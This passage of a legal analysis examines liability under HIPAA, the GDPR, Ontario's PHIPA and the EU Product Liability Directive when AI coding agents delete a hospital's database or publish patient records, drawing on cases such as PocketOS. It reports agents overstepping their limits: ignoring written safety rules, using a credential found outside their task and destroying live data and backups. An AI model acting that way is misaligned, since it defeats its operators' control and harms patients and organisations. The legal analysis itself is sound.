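The provider in that case may not know that it holds PHI. It could invoke section 160.410(c), which bars a penalty if the violation did not involve willful neglect and the organisation corrected it within 30 days of when it knew, or should have known, of the violation. Willful neglect means a conscious failure to comply or reckless indifference to the duty to do so. A provider that knew hospitals were regularly sending it records without BAAs would have a weaker defence.

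BCLP notes that covered entities tend to make the opposite mistake of assuming every service provider is a business associate and pressing it to sign a business associate agreement (BAA). A tool maker that signs one when it isn't a business associate takes on contractual duties that HIPAA would not have imposed.

### Event A: the deleted database

In event A, the agent deletes the hospital's live database and its backups. The contractor is the most clearly responsible party. It left a credential with full rights where the agent could find it, and that credential could also be used to destroy the backups. These facts point to failures of risk management, access control and backup planning. Having told the agent to leave the live database alone would be a poor defence. The loss alone does not prove a violation, however, because the Security Rule requires only reasonable safeguards.

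The developer would not face a civil penalty under section 160.402, which applies only to covered entities and business associates. But the contractor must apply appropriate sanctions to workforce members who break its security policies. If the contractor had no policy on coding agents, it may have little basis for sanctioning the developer.

The hospital also has duties under the Security Rule, including having its own contingency plan. It can rely on the contractor to do much of the work if the two have a business associate agreement (BAA). Whether the hospital is also liable for the contractor's violations depends on how much control it has over the contractor's work. A hospital whose IT staff assign each repair and tell the contractor how to do it is more likely to be liable than one that only pays for a working records system.

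The tool maker has no HIPAA liability if it never received PHI, even if its default settings let the agent delete a database without approval. The model provider may be a business associate if the agent sent it patient records while debugging. Its Security Rule duties would then cover the records in those prompts, but they do not clearly extend to a command that its model produced and the harness ran on someone else's database.

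HHS states that a cloud host is not responsible for compliance failures "attributable solely to the actions or inactions of the customer," and the exposed credential was the contractor's failure. The host might still bear some responsibility if it had agreed to look after the backups. HHS advises the parties to put in writing who will handle which safeguards, and OCR considers those agreements when it investigates.

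### Event B: the published test file

In event B, the agent publishes a file with the records of 1,200 patients. Before the agent did anything, the developer had copied real records into a project folder, which put the contractor in breach of the minimum necessary standard unless the test needed all of them. The upload was a disclosure, which eCFR defines to include giving anyone outside the organisation access to the information. Nothing in the Privacy Rule allows a contractor to publish patient records on a code site.

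The contractor is again responsible for the developer's conduct, and the hospital's liability depends on its control over the work. In an example HHS gives in the Federal Register, a business associate that is a hospital's agent discloses more than the minimum necessary to a health plan. It would probably be acting within the scope of agency, even if the hospital had clearly told it not to do this. A hospital that directs the contractor's work could not rely on having forbidden real data in tests as a defence.

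The model provider becomes a business associate if the agent read the test file and sent its contents in a prompt, but the copy that became public did not come from the provider. The tool maker has no HIPAA duties unless it also received the records. The disclosure did not involve the cloud host's systems.

More than one organisation can be liable for the same event. Under section 160.402(b), HHS must penalise each covered entity or business associate responsible for a violation, so the hospital cannot avoid liability by blaming the contractor. The contractor, too, can avoid a penalty under the 30-day defence if it shows that it did not act with willful neglect and that it corrected the violation in time.

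### The current state of the rules

The Security Rule could become stricter, but probably not soon. HHS proposed major changes in January 2025 that, according to Emmert, would make encryption required instead of addressable. The EHR Association, a trade group for companies that make health record software, reports in its post *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) that the final rule is no longer on HHS's regulatory agenda. The association expects a delay until at least July 2027 and has asked for a new proposal. Until the rule changes, the existing duties apply.

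The Privacy Rule has changed more recently. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's audit office, records that HHS published an amended rule on 19 November 2026 and that it takes effect on 19 January 2027. HIPAA's general provisions give organisations 180 days from the effective date to comply, unless a rule states otherwise, so the deadline would be mid-July 2027.

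The main changes in the final HIPAA Privacy Rule do not shift responsibility for the software an organisation uses. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) lists them as a 15-day deadline for giving patients their records, free transfers to personal health apps, online fee schedules and wider sharing with social services. OCR's director, Paula Stannard, told Hughes she was "convinced" the rule would improve data sharing and care coordination (*Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*, 2026).

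OCR does not appear to have issued guidance specifically on AI agents. Its clearest relevant statement came at the April conference, where, according to Morgan Lewis, Stannard said that organisations should apply the Security Rule to AI as they would to any other technology. OCR also named data leaks and the exposure of PHI without a BAA among the main risks. A speech does not bind a court, but it is a good indication of how OCR would approach event A or event B.

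### Objections

The Security Rule dates from 2003, long before coding agents existed, and several of its duties assume a human being. An organisation can train and discipline a developer, but a sanctions policy has no effect on a program. The more serious difficulty is that "reasonable and appropriate" has no settled meaning for coding agents. It is unclear, for example, whether a contractor may let an automated classifier approve commands on a system that holds PHI, or whether a person must approve each one.

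This uncertainty is about what the organisation should have done, and it doesn't change which organisation is accountable. HHS deliberately avoided tying the Security Rule to particular technologies, and the rule explicitly mentions software programs. New guidance on agents would help contractors choose safeguards and make enforcement more predictable, but it would not need to create a new responsible party.

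HIPAA also gives patients no right to sue. A patient whose records appear on a public code site can complain to HHS, normally within 180 days of learning of the problem. OCR must investigate if a preliminary review suggests willful neglect and may investigate other complaints, but patients cannot use a complaint to claim compensation. This is a real weakness in the case for existing law for harmed patients.

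Other parts of US law fill some of the gap. State attorneys general can bring civil actions under HIPAA on behalf of their residents, and HHS can share evidence with them. Patients can also sue under state law, for instance for negligence, and HIPAA leaves stricter state privacy laws in force. Emmert describes a California class action over an AI tool that records conversations between doctors and patients. The plaintiffs rely on state privacy and medical confidentiality laws and the federal Wiretap Act, so they do not need a right to sue under HIPAA.

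The last objection is that HIPAA does not cover some companies that hold health records. If a patient sends records to a fitness or fertility app, the app's developer is usually neither a covered entity nor a business associate. A coding agent could then delete or publish those records without the developer violating HIPAA. The free transfers in the amended Privacy Rule may well increase the amount of data that such companies hold.

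Such companies still have legal duties. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive practices, such as promising to keep health data private and then failing to protect them. Its Health Breach Notification Rule requires many health apps outside HIPAA to notify users when someone acquires their records without authorisation. That rule is much more likely to apply to a leak like event B than to a deletion like event A.

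Some state laws go further. In a checklist for health care organisations, the law firm Morgan Lewis cites Washington's My Health My Data Act and the California Consumer Privacy Act as laws that can apply to health data when HIPAA does not. The firm adds that a White House order to review state AI regulation makes the future of some state rules uncertain. Protection outside HIPAA therefore depends partly on where the patient lives, but the FTC and the states would normally look first at the company that held the data and deployed the agent.

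## Why the GDPR and similar laws hold the deploying organisation responsible

The GDPR applies to almost any organisation that processes personal data in the EU, so it also covers the fitness and fertility apps that HIPAA leaves out because it applies only to a fixed set of organisations. Most of the GDPR's duties fall on the controller (the hospital in the invented example), and some fall directly on the processor (the contractor that deployed the agent). The agent can be neither, because the GDPR limits both roles to people, companies, public authorities and other bodies.

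Either organisation might still argue that the agent acted on its own. Regulators in Spain and the UK have rejected this argument in general terms, and the EU Court of Justice has rejected similar arguments about employees and outside developers.

### The Spanish guidance

The Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, issued *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* on 18 February 2026. Pliauškaitė, in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, described it as the first guidance on AI agents this detailed from a European data protection authority. According to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, its main point is the distinction between execution and responsibility: an agent may carry out the work, but the law attributes the processing to the controller or processor that deploys it.

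The AEPD reasons that an agent is a means of processing data. The controller chooses the means, so it must make sure that the processing is lawful, whatever technology it picks. To avoid what it calls "technological fog", the AEPD suggests imagining that people did the agent's work. For example, an office assistant, an outside travel agency or an AI agent could arrange an employee's business trip with the same data, and the legal analysis would start in the same way for each. Likewise, if a junior engineer at the contractor had deleted the hospital's database, the contractor would still have its duties.

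Under the GDPR, a company that receives personal data by supplying the model or the whole agent as an online service is usually a processor. A supplier that receives no personal data and cannot link a request to a user usually has no role. Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) expects the controller to document where the data go and what role each outside company has.

The AEPD also warns against shifting all responsibility to the person who uses or supervises the agent. That person should have clear, limited responsibilities, but the controller must still take care in choosing the agent and designing the work. A contractor could not end an investigation by showing that a tired developer had approved the command that deleted or exposed the records.

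The guidance is not binding law, and the AEPD calls it an introductory study. But the AEPD enforces the GDPR in Spain, so a Spanish hospital would be unwise to ignore it. *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques* (Hennis, 2026) reports that in October the authority told users of AI agents to give them limited rather than unrestricted access.

### The UK regulator and the European Data Protection Board

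The UK has kept its own version of the GDPR since leaving the EU. In a January 2026 report on AI agents, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), concluded that organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they develop, deploy or integrate into their systems. In the chapter *Data protection and privacy risks*, the ICO adds that agents are not legal entities, even if organisations try to blame them for errors.

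The report has less authority than the Spanish document. Inside Privacy, in *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*, points out that the ICO expressly did not intend it as guidance. In May, the ICO (2026) promised dedicated guidance on agents and a code of practice on AI. Its tone has since become firmer. On 8 October, its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance", as Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, reported. The ICO had also contacted several developers after reports that agents were getting round safeguards, according to Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*

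The ICO then asked for evidence on agents by 20 November. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) lists security, logging and who counts as a controller among the themes. The ICO is therefore sure that some organisation is responsible, but less sure how to divide the roles when several companies supply parts of one agent. Its January report had already listed this problem among the new risks.

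The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the EU's national regulators, does not appear to have issued guidelines on agents. Its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), adopted in July, concern the collection of training data, but they call for a case-by-case analysis of who is a controller, joint controller or processor. The same approach would suit agents. In its annual report for 2025, the EDPB (2026) also announced joint guidelines with the European Commission, planned for 2026, on how the EU's AI Act and data protection law interact.

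Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises many of the largest technology companies under the GDPR because they have their EU headquarters there. *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, says the regulator had been in contact with several of them about agents in the preceding weeks. The suppliers would make any resulting changes, but these would not relieve a hospital of its own duties.

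### The controller's duties, step by step

If the contractor wants to use a coding agent on the hospital's records system, the hospital's duties begin before the agent runs its first command.

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the processing of health data unless an exception applies. A hospital can usually rely on the exceptions for medical care and for managing health care systems. Repairing its records software plausibly falls under these exceptions, but publishing a patient's diagnosis does not. The AEPD warns that an agent whose reasoning drifts from its task may process health data in breach of Article 9, for example by opening medical notes while fixing a calendar.

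Under the general principles in Article 5, the hospital may collect data only for specified purposes and must not use more than those purposes require. The ICO applies this limit to agents, advising organisations not to give an agent access to information just because it might be useful later. The hospital must also protect the data against unauthorised processing and accidental loss. Article 5(2) adds that the controller must be able to show that it complies, so good intentions will not help much without written records.

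Under Article 35, the hospital must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts any processing that is likely to create a high risk for patients. The article lists large-scale processing of health data as one such case. The AEPD says that organisations should review an existing assessment when they introduce an agent, though it does not think that using an agent always requires a new one. A hospital with 40,000 patients on its system should already have an assessment, but that assessment may well predate coding agents.

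Under Article 28, the hospital may use a contractor as a processor only if the contractor offers sufficient guarantees and signs a data processing agreement. The contractor needs the hospital's written authorisation before it brings in another processor. If the authorisation is general, the contractor must tell the hospital about each new processor and give it a chance to object. A contractor that starts sending patient records to a model provider without meeting these conditions has broken Article 28, even if the provider keeps the records safe.

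When the stakes are high, the AEPD recommends testing the agent and studying incidents that other controllers have reported, as well as reviewing the paperwork. The deletions at SaaStr and PocketOS are obvious examples for a hospital to raise with its contractor.

Article 25 requires data protection by design and by default. By default, personal data must not become accessible to an indefinite number of people without the individual's intervention. An agent that can publish a project folder containing patient records fails this test. The AEPD suggests design measures such as temporary credentials, isolated environments and automatic stops when an agent starts accessing data in bulk. It also calls for human approval before irreversible actions such as permanent deletion.

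Article 32 requires both the hospital and the contractor to choose security measures appropriate to the risk, taking into account cost and the state of the art. These can include encryption, ways to restore data quickly after an incident, and regular tests of whether the measures work. Like HIPAA, the article does not require perfect protection.

The AEPD offers the "Rule of 2" as a minimum for agents. Without human supervision, an agent should not be able to do all three of these things: process input that the organisation does not control, reach sensitive information, and act automatically. A coding agent that reads public web pages, holds a credential for a patient database and runs its own commands can do all three, so the contractor must remove at least one of these abilities. The rule mainly guards against attackers who hide instructions in a web page or file. It might not have prevented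 event A, where the agent deleted the database without any outside prompting.

Article 24 requires the controller to keep its measures under review and update them where necessary. In the AEPD's view, adding an agent to existing processing calls for a new round of risk management. The agent can also change after the hospital has approved it. For instance, an assessment written before Claude Code changed its default approval mode may describe safeguards that no longer apply. The AEPD advises organisations to control when such updates go live.

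### When a processor becomes a controller

A processor may handle personal data only on the controller's documented instructions. If it breaks the GDPR by deciding the purposes and means of processing itself, it counts as a controller for that processing under Article 28(10). For example, if the contractor copied the hospital's records to train a scheduling product that it planned to sell, it would owe the patients a controller's full duties for the copied data. It would need a legal basis and an exception under Article 9, and it probably could not find either. It would remain a processor for its ordinary work on the records system.

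A model provider can make the same change if it keeps a prompt to train its next model, because it is then pursuing its own purpose. The AEPD gives retraining language models as an example of such a purpose and accepts that it may sometimes be lawful. Retraining on patient records that a developer pasted into a personal account seems unlikely to be lawful, since neither the hospital nor the patients would know about it.

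Article 28(10) fits less well when an agent makes a mistake by itself. In event A, nobody at the contractor adopted a new purpose. They wanted to repair the records system, but their tool destroyed the data. This is better understood as a processor's failure to follow the hospital's instructions and keep the data secure. OpenAI's position in the Medicare case was different because no Australian agency had engaged the company. If the GDPR had applied and the agent had retrieved personal data, OpenAI would probably have been a controller from the start, since the agent was working on OpenAI's own research.

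### Four rulings by the EU Court of Justice

The EU Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on an AI agent's mistake, but four of its recent judgments deal with arguments that a hospital or contractor would probably raise.

A hospital can be a controller even if it neither ran the software nor agreed to what the software did. In case C-683/21, decided in December 2023, Lithuania's public health centre had asked a company to develop a Covid-19 app and had discussed details such as the questions for users. The centre never bought the app, but the company released it. The Court held that an organisation in this position can be a controller if it took part in deciding the purposes and means of the processing. This applies even if it processed no data itself and never agreed to the release, unless it expressly objected beforehand.

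The Court also confirmed in that case that testing software with personal data counts as processing, unless the data are anonymous or fictitious. The law therefore covers a developer's test file of real patients' data. A regulator can also fine a controller for what its processor does on its behalf, unless the processor acts for its own purposes, in a way that is incompatible with the arrangements the controller set, or in a way the controller cannot reasonably be thought to have consented to.

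On the same day, in case C-807/21, the Court held that a regulator may fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent infringement, but it did not require the regulator to identify a guilty employee or show that managers knew about the infringement. A company is responsible for anyone who acts in the course of its business and on its behalf. The case concerned Deutsche Wohnen, a German property company that faced a fine of over €14 million for its storage of tenants' data.

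Investigators do not need to explain why a model produced a particular command, but they must find that the organisation itself was at fault, for example for choosing to leave a powerful credential in a project folder. HIPAA requires less, because an organisation can violate it without being negligent.

The third argument is that a controller must prove after a breach that its security measures were appropriate. The Court held this in case C-340/21, after hackers stole data from Bulgaria's tax authority and published information on more than six million people. It also held that a court must examine the measures in substance, and that unauthorised disclosure by a third party does not by itself prove they were inadequate. A hospital would need evidence from the contractor to prove that its measures were appropriate.

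Finally, an organisation may argue that someone disobeyed its instructions. In case C-741/21, decided in April 2024, a German lawyer had objected to marketing from juris, which operates a legal database, but kept receiving it. The company argued, among other things, that an employee had not followed its instructions. The EU Court of Justice held that this was not enough to escape liability for compensation. A controller must ensure that its staff apply its instructions correctly, and it is exempt only if it proves that no breach of its own duties caused the damage.

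### An agent that ignores written instructions

The C-741/21 ruling does not directly cover a coding agent. The Court relied on Article 29, which concerns persons acting under the controller's authority, and on Article 32(4), which refers to natural persons, and software is neither. A contractor could argue that an agent that disregards an instruction is more like a machine with a hidden defect than a disobedient employee, and that the contractor could not have known of the defect.

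The Court's reasoning still applies fairly well to agents. If a company could avoid liability by showing that it had given the right instruction, patients would lose protection whenever somebody failed to follow it. The case for holding the company responsible is arguably stronger with an agent, because a contractor can withhold the live database credential from it, while an employee may need broad access to do a job and can break a rule on any day. The ICO notes that many current agents let the deployer set which actions they may take and which information they can reach. A contractor that could have used such a setting but relied on a sentence in a prompt chose the weaker safeguard.

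The written instruction never to touch the live database could even count against the contractor. It shows that someone foresaw the danger, which makes negligence harder to deny if the instruction was the only safeguard.

The argument is weaker if the contractor used a technical control and it failed. For example, the contractor may have blocked the agent from deleting anything, tested the block and kept separate backups, but a fault in the tool maker's software let a delete command through. The contractor might then be able to prove that no breach of its own duties caused the damage, which could exempt it under C-741/21. A regulator would also struggle to show the negligence that C-807/21 requires for a fine.

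### The two events under the GDPR

In event A, the contractor again has the most to explain, because one credential could delete both the live database and the backups. The reasoning in C-340/21 probably applies to deletion too, so the loss alone would not prove poor security. But somebody would have to justify giving one credential that much access, and it is hard to think of a good reason for it.

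The hospital could argue that it had authorised repairs, not the destruction of its records. If that is right, the agent's action was incompatible with the arrangements the hospital had set, and under C-683/21 the hospital should not pay a fine for it. The hospital would still be responsible for its own failures, and it may have breached Articles 28 and 32 if it never asked how the contractor protected the backups.

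As under HIPAA, the infringement in event B began when the contractor's developer created the test file, unless the test needed all those records. No exception in Article 9 permits the upload to a public site. C-340/21 would not help the contractor much either, because its own tool published the file and no hacker was involved.

Here the hospital's position depends on whether it had accepted the use of real records in tests. A hospital that forbade this and checked that the contractor complied could argue that the testing fell outside their arrangements. A hospital that supplied live data for testing would find that much harder to argue. The hospital may also have to report either event under Articles 33 and 34.

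The other parties have smaller roles.

| Party | Event A | Event B |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Acts under the contractor's authority, so the contractor normally answers for the mistake | The same |
| Tool maker | No duties unless it processes personal data | The same |
| Model provider | Must secure any records that reached it in prompts | The same, but the public copy did not come from its systems |
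| Cloud host | Must secure its storage, including any backups it agreed to keep | No part in the upload |

The cloud host's duties could matter more than the table shows. Railway kept PocketOS's data and backups on one volume. A host that did the same with patient records would be a processor with its own duties under Article 32, and a regulator could ask whether the design was adequate.

### Ontario's reasoning in the Otter case

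Ontario's health privacy law, the Personal Health Information Protection Act (PHIPA), places its main duties on "custodians" such as hospitals. A custodian must take reasonable steps to protect health information against loss and unauthorised disclosure. It also remains responsible for information handled by its "agents", the law's term for people who act on the custodian's behalf.

In the Otter case, the hospital had not approved the AI tool and no longer employed the person who used it. According to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a physician who left the hospital in June 2023 had used a personal email address for meeting invitations, contrary to hospital policy, and the organiser never removed that address. When the physician installed Otter on a personal device in September 2024, the tool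 found the invitation in the calendar and joined the meeting. Scassa stresses in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* that Otter can join, transcribe and share a meeting without direct action by the user.

The Commissioner's analyst focused on what the hospital could control. She recommended that the hospital check whether departing staff lose all access, including to calendar invitations, and that hosts approve each participant before anyone discusses patients. The hospital had asked the physician to ask Otter to delete the recording, but the physician did not reply. The analyst wrote that the hospital, as the custodian, should have sent Otter its own request.

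That last point applies to event B, where most of the screenshots that Glow Labs found were in repositories under employees' own usernames. An organisation that discovers patient records in such a repository should itself contact the code site rather than leave it to the developer who owns the account.

The letter is only modest evidence of how Ontario would treat a coding agent. It contains an analyst's recommendations, not a formal order, and relies on facts the hospital reported. Because the analyst was writing to the hospital, the letter does not settle whether Otter had duties of its own.

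Ontario does not hold custodians responsible for every misuse of their systems. In the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *PHIPA Decision 298* (2025), a physician had searched a shared hospital record system for newborn boys and offered their parents circumcisions at a private clinic. The Commissioner found that the hospital had reasonable safeguards at the time, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *First Administrative Monetary Penalties Imposed Under PHIPA*, and imposed penalties on the physician and the clinic. If a coding agent had done something similar, there would have been no independent wrongdoer to penalise, so the Commissioner would probably have examined the hospital's safeguards more closely.

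### Steps that nobody could foresee

Critics can fairly object that a controller cannot supervise steps it cannot foresee. A developer who asks an agent for a bug fix does not choose each command, and the same request may produce different commands the next day. The AEPD accepts much of this objection, writing that unpredictable behaviour undermines many of the guarantees of responsibility and accountability that people took for granted with traditional software.

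The AEPD replies that such behaviour results from inadequate control over a system's data sources, services, versions and memory, and is not inherent in agents. This seems too optimistic for a contractor that rents its model from another company. Tight controls can limit what an agent does, but the contractor cannot inspect or fix the model's reasoning.

The ICO concedes that developers and deployers do not fully control an agent's behaviour, but points out that they still control whether to deploy the agent and how much risk to tolerate. They only needed to foresee that a program able to run any command, with a credential able to delete everything, might one day delete everything, even if they could not predict which credential it would find or when. The AEPD similarly tells organisations to assume that failures will happen and to plan to limit the damage.

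This answer works well for events A and B, because ordinary limits on access would have prevented both. It works less well if an agent finds a previously unknown flaw in a cloud host's software and uses it to reach records that nobody had given it access to. The hospital and the contractor might then have met all their duties, in which case a regulator would have no negligence to punish.

The ICO's answer also does little to hold the companies that build agents responsible. The AEPD traces an agent's behaviour to its developers as well as to those who deploy and use it, and the ICO expects suppliers to practise good governance before they sell a system. But the GDPR binds a supplier only if it processes personal data, and recital 78 merely encourages other suppliers to take data protection into account. A company that receives no patient data therefore does not infringe the GDPR by selling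 an agent that deletes databases without asking.

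## The case for making tool makers and model providers answerable

HIPAA and the GDPR bind only suppliers that handle patient data, so a tool maker whose product deletes a hospital's database may owe the patients nothing under either law. People who want vendors held accountable too think this leaves out the company best placed to prevent the harm.

The tool maker decides which commands the agent can run without approval, what warnings the developer sees, and what the default settings are. A hospital's contractor can tighten those settings, but only if it knows they exist and understands the danger.

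Vendors can also learn from failures across many customers. Agents at more than 300 organisations published screenshots, and each organisation could see at most its own leak. The company behind an agent could in principle notice such a pattern, although outside researchers noticed this one first. A vendor that knows about a fault can fix it for every customer, whereas thousands of contractors would each have to work around it. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called a party in this position the "cheapest cost avoider" and argued that accident law should generally make that party bear the costs.

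None of this excuses the contractor, because the argument is for adding vendors to the list of liable companies.

### The dispute after PocketOS

After a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database, the company's founder, Crane, and its cloud host argued in public about who was to blame. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane accused the tool maker, Cursor, of selling safeguards that did not work. Cursor's documentation describes "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from damaging live systems. PocketOS had also added its own safety rules to the project and was paying for Anthropic's flagship model, but the agent deleted the database anyway. Crane listed earlier complaints about Cursor too, including a critical bug in Plan Mode that a Cursor employee acknowledged in December 2025. Plan Mode is supposed to stop the agent from changing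 anything until the user approves.

Crane's charges against Railway, the cloud host, were more serious. The agent had found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane says Railway never warned that the token could also delete storage volumes. Railway was encouraging customers to connect AI agents to its platform and had promoted this the day before the deletion. Crane wants vendors to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, limit what each token can do, keep backups separate from live data and publish recovery times. He calls written instructions to the model "advisory, not enforcing" and wants vendors to stop relying on them.

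Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The request had a valid token, so Railway's system carried it out as it would for a developer or an automated script. This defence is reasonable up to a point, because companies run many such scripts with nobody there to answer a confirmation prompt. Railway also said it offered narrower tokens and that PocketOS's token had the broadest access available.

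Crane had written that every Railway token had full powers, so the two accounts conflict. But Railway conceded that its website did not make the choice of token obvious, and that the easiest route gave customers more access than they needed for the work. By either account, a customer could create a dangerous token without realising it.

The data loss was less severe than Crane first reported. Railway recovered the whole database, and its chief executive, Jake Cooper, credited several layers of backups (Willing, 2026, *Claude-Powered Cursor AI Agent Deletes an Entire Company Database in 9 Seconds*). By then, people had already arrived to collect cars from PocketOS's customers, who had no record of the bookings.

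Railway's response to the incident supports the case for holding vendors accountable, because it made a change that no customer could have made. Its dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletion requests sent directly by software took effect at once. On 1 May, a week after the incident, Railway (2026) announced that the 48-hour period now applied to both.

The weakness had appeared before. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer reported losing a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. Only Railway could have connected the two losses. A Railway employee explained in the thread that a deletion by this route was immediate and permanent. The thread mentions no AI agent, which suggests that ordinary software could trigger the same fault.

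The dispute is less informative about model providers. Crane said he would write separately about how much responsibility lay with Anthropic rather than with the companies that had built products around its model.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

From 9 December 2026, EU law is due to let injured people claim against software makers regardless of who handled the data. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, without proof of fault. It counts software as a product, whether it is installed or used online, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer.

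A tool maker is therefore the manufacturer of its coding agent. The language model is probably a component, so the model provider would be liable alongside the tool maker if a fault in the model made the agent defective. The directive does not cover free, open-source software that its developers supply non-commercially, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software.

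The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December, corrected from 9 December in the published text, according to the law firm Reed Smith's guide, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Products already on sale stay under the 1985 directive. However, coding agents change constantly, and a substantially modified product counts as a new one. If a tool maker replaced manual approval with automatic approval, and its original risk assessment had not foreseen this, an older agent might come under the new rules.

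Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some careless use. A warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe, so a tool maker could not defend itself just by pointing to a notice that AI agents make mistakes. Under the directive's introductory notes (recitals), a manufacturer also remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm.

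The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The recitals give the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain how an AI system works internally. This matters for coding agents because even their makers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular command.

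Under Article 13, a contractor's carelessness does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the injured person, so the tool maker would not be protected just because a contractor left a powerful credential in a project folder. Manufacturers can still try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge at the time. A model provider can also argue that the fault lay in the agent's design, for instance because the harness ran every command without a check.

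### Limits on claims for hospital records

The directive covers the destruction of data, including the cost of restoring files, but two restrictions exclude almost all of the loss from the deleted hospital database in event A.

Only natural persons (human beings) can claim under these rules, so neither the hospital nor the contractor could recover the cost of rebuilding the hospital's records. PocketOS would also have had no claim.

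The directive also excludes data used for professional purposes, even if the data has other uses too (recital 22). A hospital uses its records to treat patients and bill them, so the records are professional data even though they describe the patients and many patients read them at home.

The European Commission's original proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022), covered more data because it excluded only data used "exclusively" for professional purposes. A patient who used an online hospital record to manage diabetes could have argued that the data also had a private use. The final wording rules out that argument, as the European Parliament's summary of the law confirms.

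When records are exposed, as in event B, patients lose their privacy, but under the directive's recitals that loss does not create liability by itself. The directive leaves compensation for data leaks to the GDPR. A patient may therefore have no claim under either law against a tool maker that never handled the data, although national negligence law might provide one.

The directive is more useful if a patient suffers physical harm. Suppose a hospital loses a record of a penicillin allergy, a doctor prescribes penicillin, and the patient has a severe reaction. The reaction is a personal injury, so the exclusion for professional data does not apply.

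| Harm | Claim against the tool maker under the directive |
|---|---|
| The hospital pays to rebuild its database | No, because the hospital is not a natural person |
| A patient loses the record itself | No, because the hospital uses the data professionally |
| Strangers can read a patient's diagnosis | Not for the loss of privacy alone |
| A patient develops a medically recognised psychological illness after a leak | Arguable, because such an illness counts as personal injury |
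| A patient receives the wrong drug because a record is missing | Yes, if the patient can establish a defect and a causal link |
| An agent deletes a private health diary on the patient's own computer | Yes, if the deletion causes a financial loss |

The penicillin claim would not be easy to win. The tool maker would argue that the hospital should have kept a paper copy or asked the patient about allergies. A court would also have to decide how much safety the public expects from a program that repairs software. If the patient had a good claim, an insurer that paid for the treatment could take over the claim where national law or a contract allows.

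### Adoption by EU countries

All 27 member states have to adopt the new rules by 9 December 2026. A directive normally binds private companies only through national legislation, so patients in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on older law. About four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished adopting the rules. Twelve countries had draft legislation, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

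Germany has since passed its new product liability law. The Bundestag, the federal parliament, was due to vote on 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and a press release the next day confirmed that the law had passed (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The new rules apply to apps and AI systems from 9 December, according to Nicolas (2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria is likely to be late. It consulted on a draft until 12 November, but the government had still not sent parliament a bill five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

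National laws will also differ in ways that matter for AI. Reed Smith reports that Finland will not let manufacturers rely on the state of scientific knowledge as a defence. The Finnish and Swedish proposals also use less demanding wording for when a court must help a claimant who struggles to prove a defect. A patient with the same injury could therefore have a better chance of winning a claim in Finland than in Germany, unless the EU Court of Justice finds that some of these differences exceed what EU law allows.

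### Claims against vendors in the United States

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, much of which courts have developed case by case. A hospital or patient who wanted to sue a tool maker would usually consider claiming negligence, a product defect, or both.

To prove negligence, the claimant has to show that the tool maker owed a duty of care, breached it, and caused harm as a result. A hospital might argue that a careful company would have made its agent ask before any irreversible deletion. The tool maker might reply that it had no duty to protect a database it knew nothing about. That reply would be weaker if the company had advertised protection for live systems, as Crane says Cursor did.

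A product defect claim focuses on the product's design and warnings. Software does not clearly qualify as a product, because the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary of US law, defines a product mainly as tangible property. Courts do not always follow that definition. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida let product claims proceed against Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, after a teenager's death. The court distinguished defects in the app's design from the ideas the chatbot expressed. The ruling came early in the case and concerned a death, which is a very different harm from the loss of a database.

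In many states, a claimant who alleges a design defect must show that a safer design was feasible. Railway's dashboard would be useful evidence, because it already let customers undo a deletion before PocketOS lost its data. The change on 1 May would help less, because federal evidence rules generally stop claimants from using a later repair to prove negligence or a defect. The rules are meant to keep companies from being afraid to make repairs.

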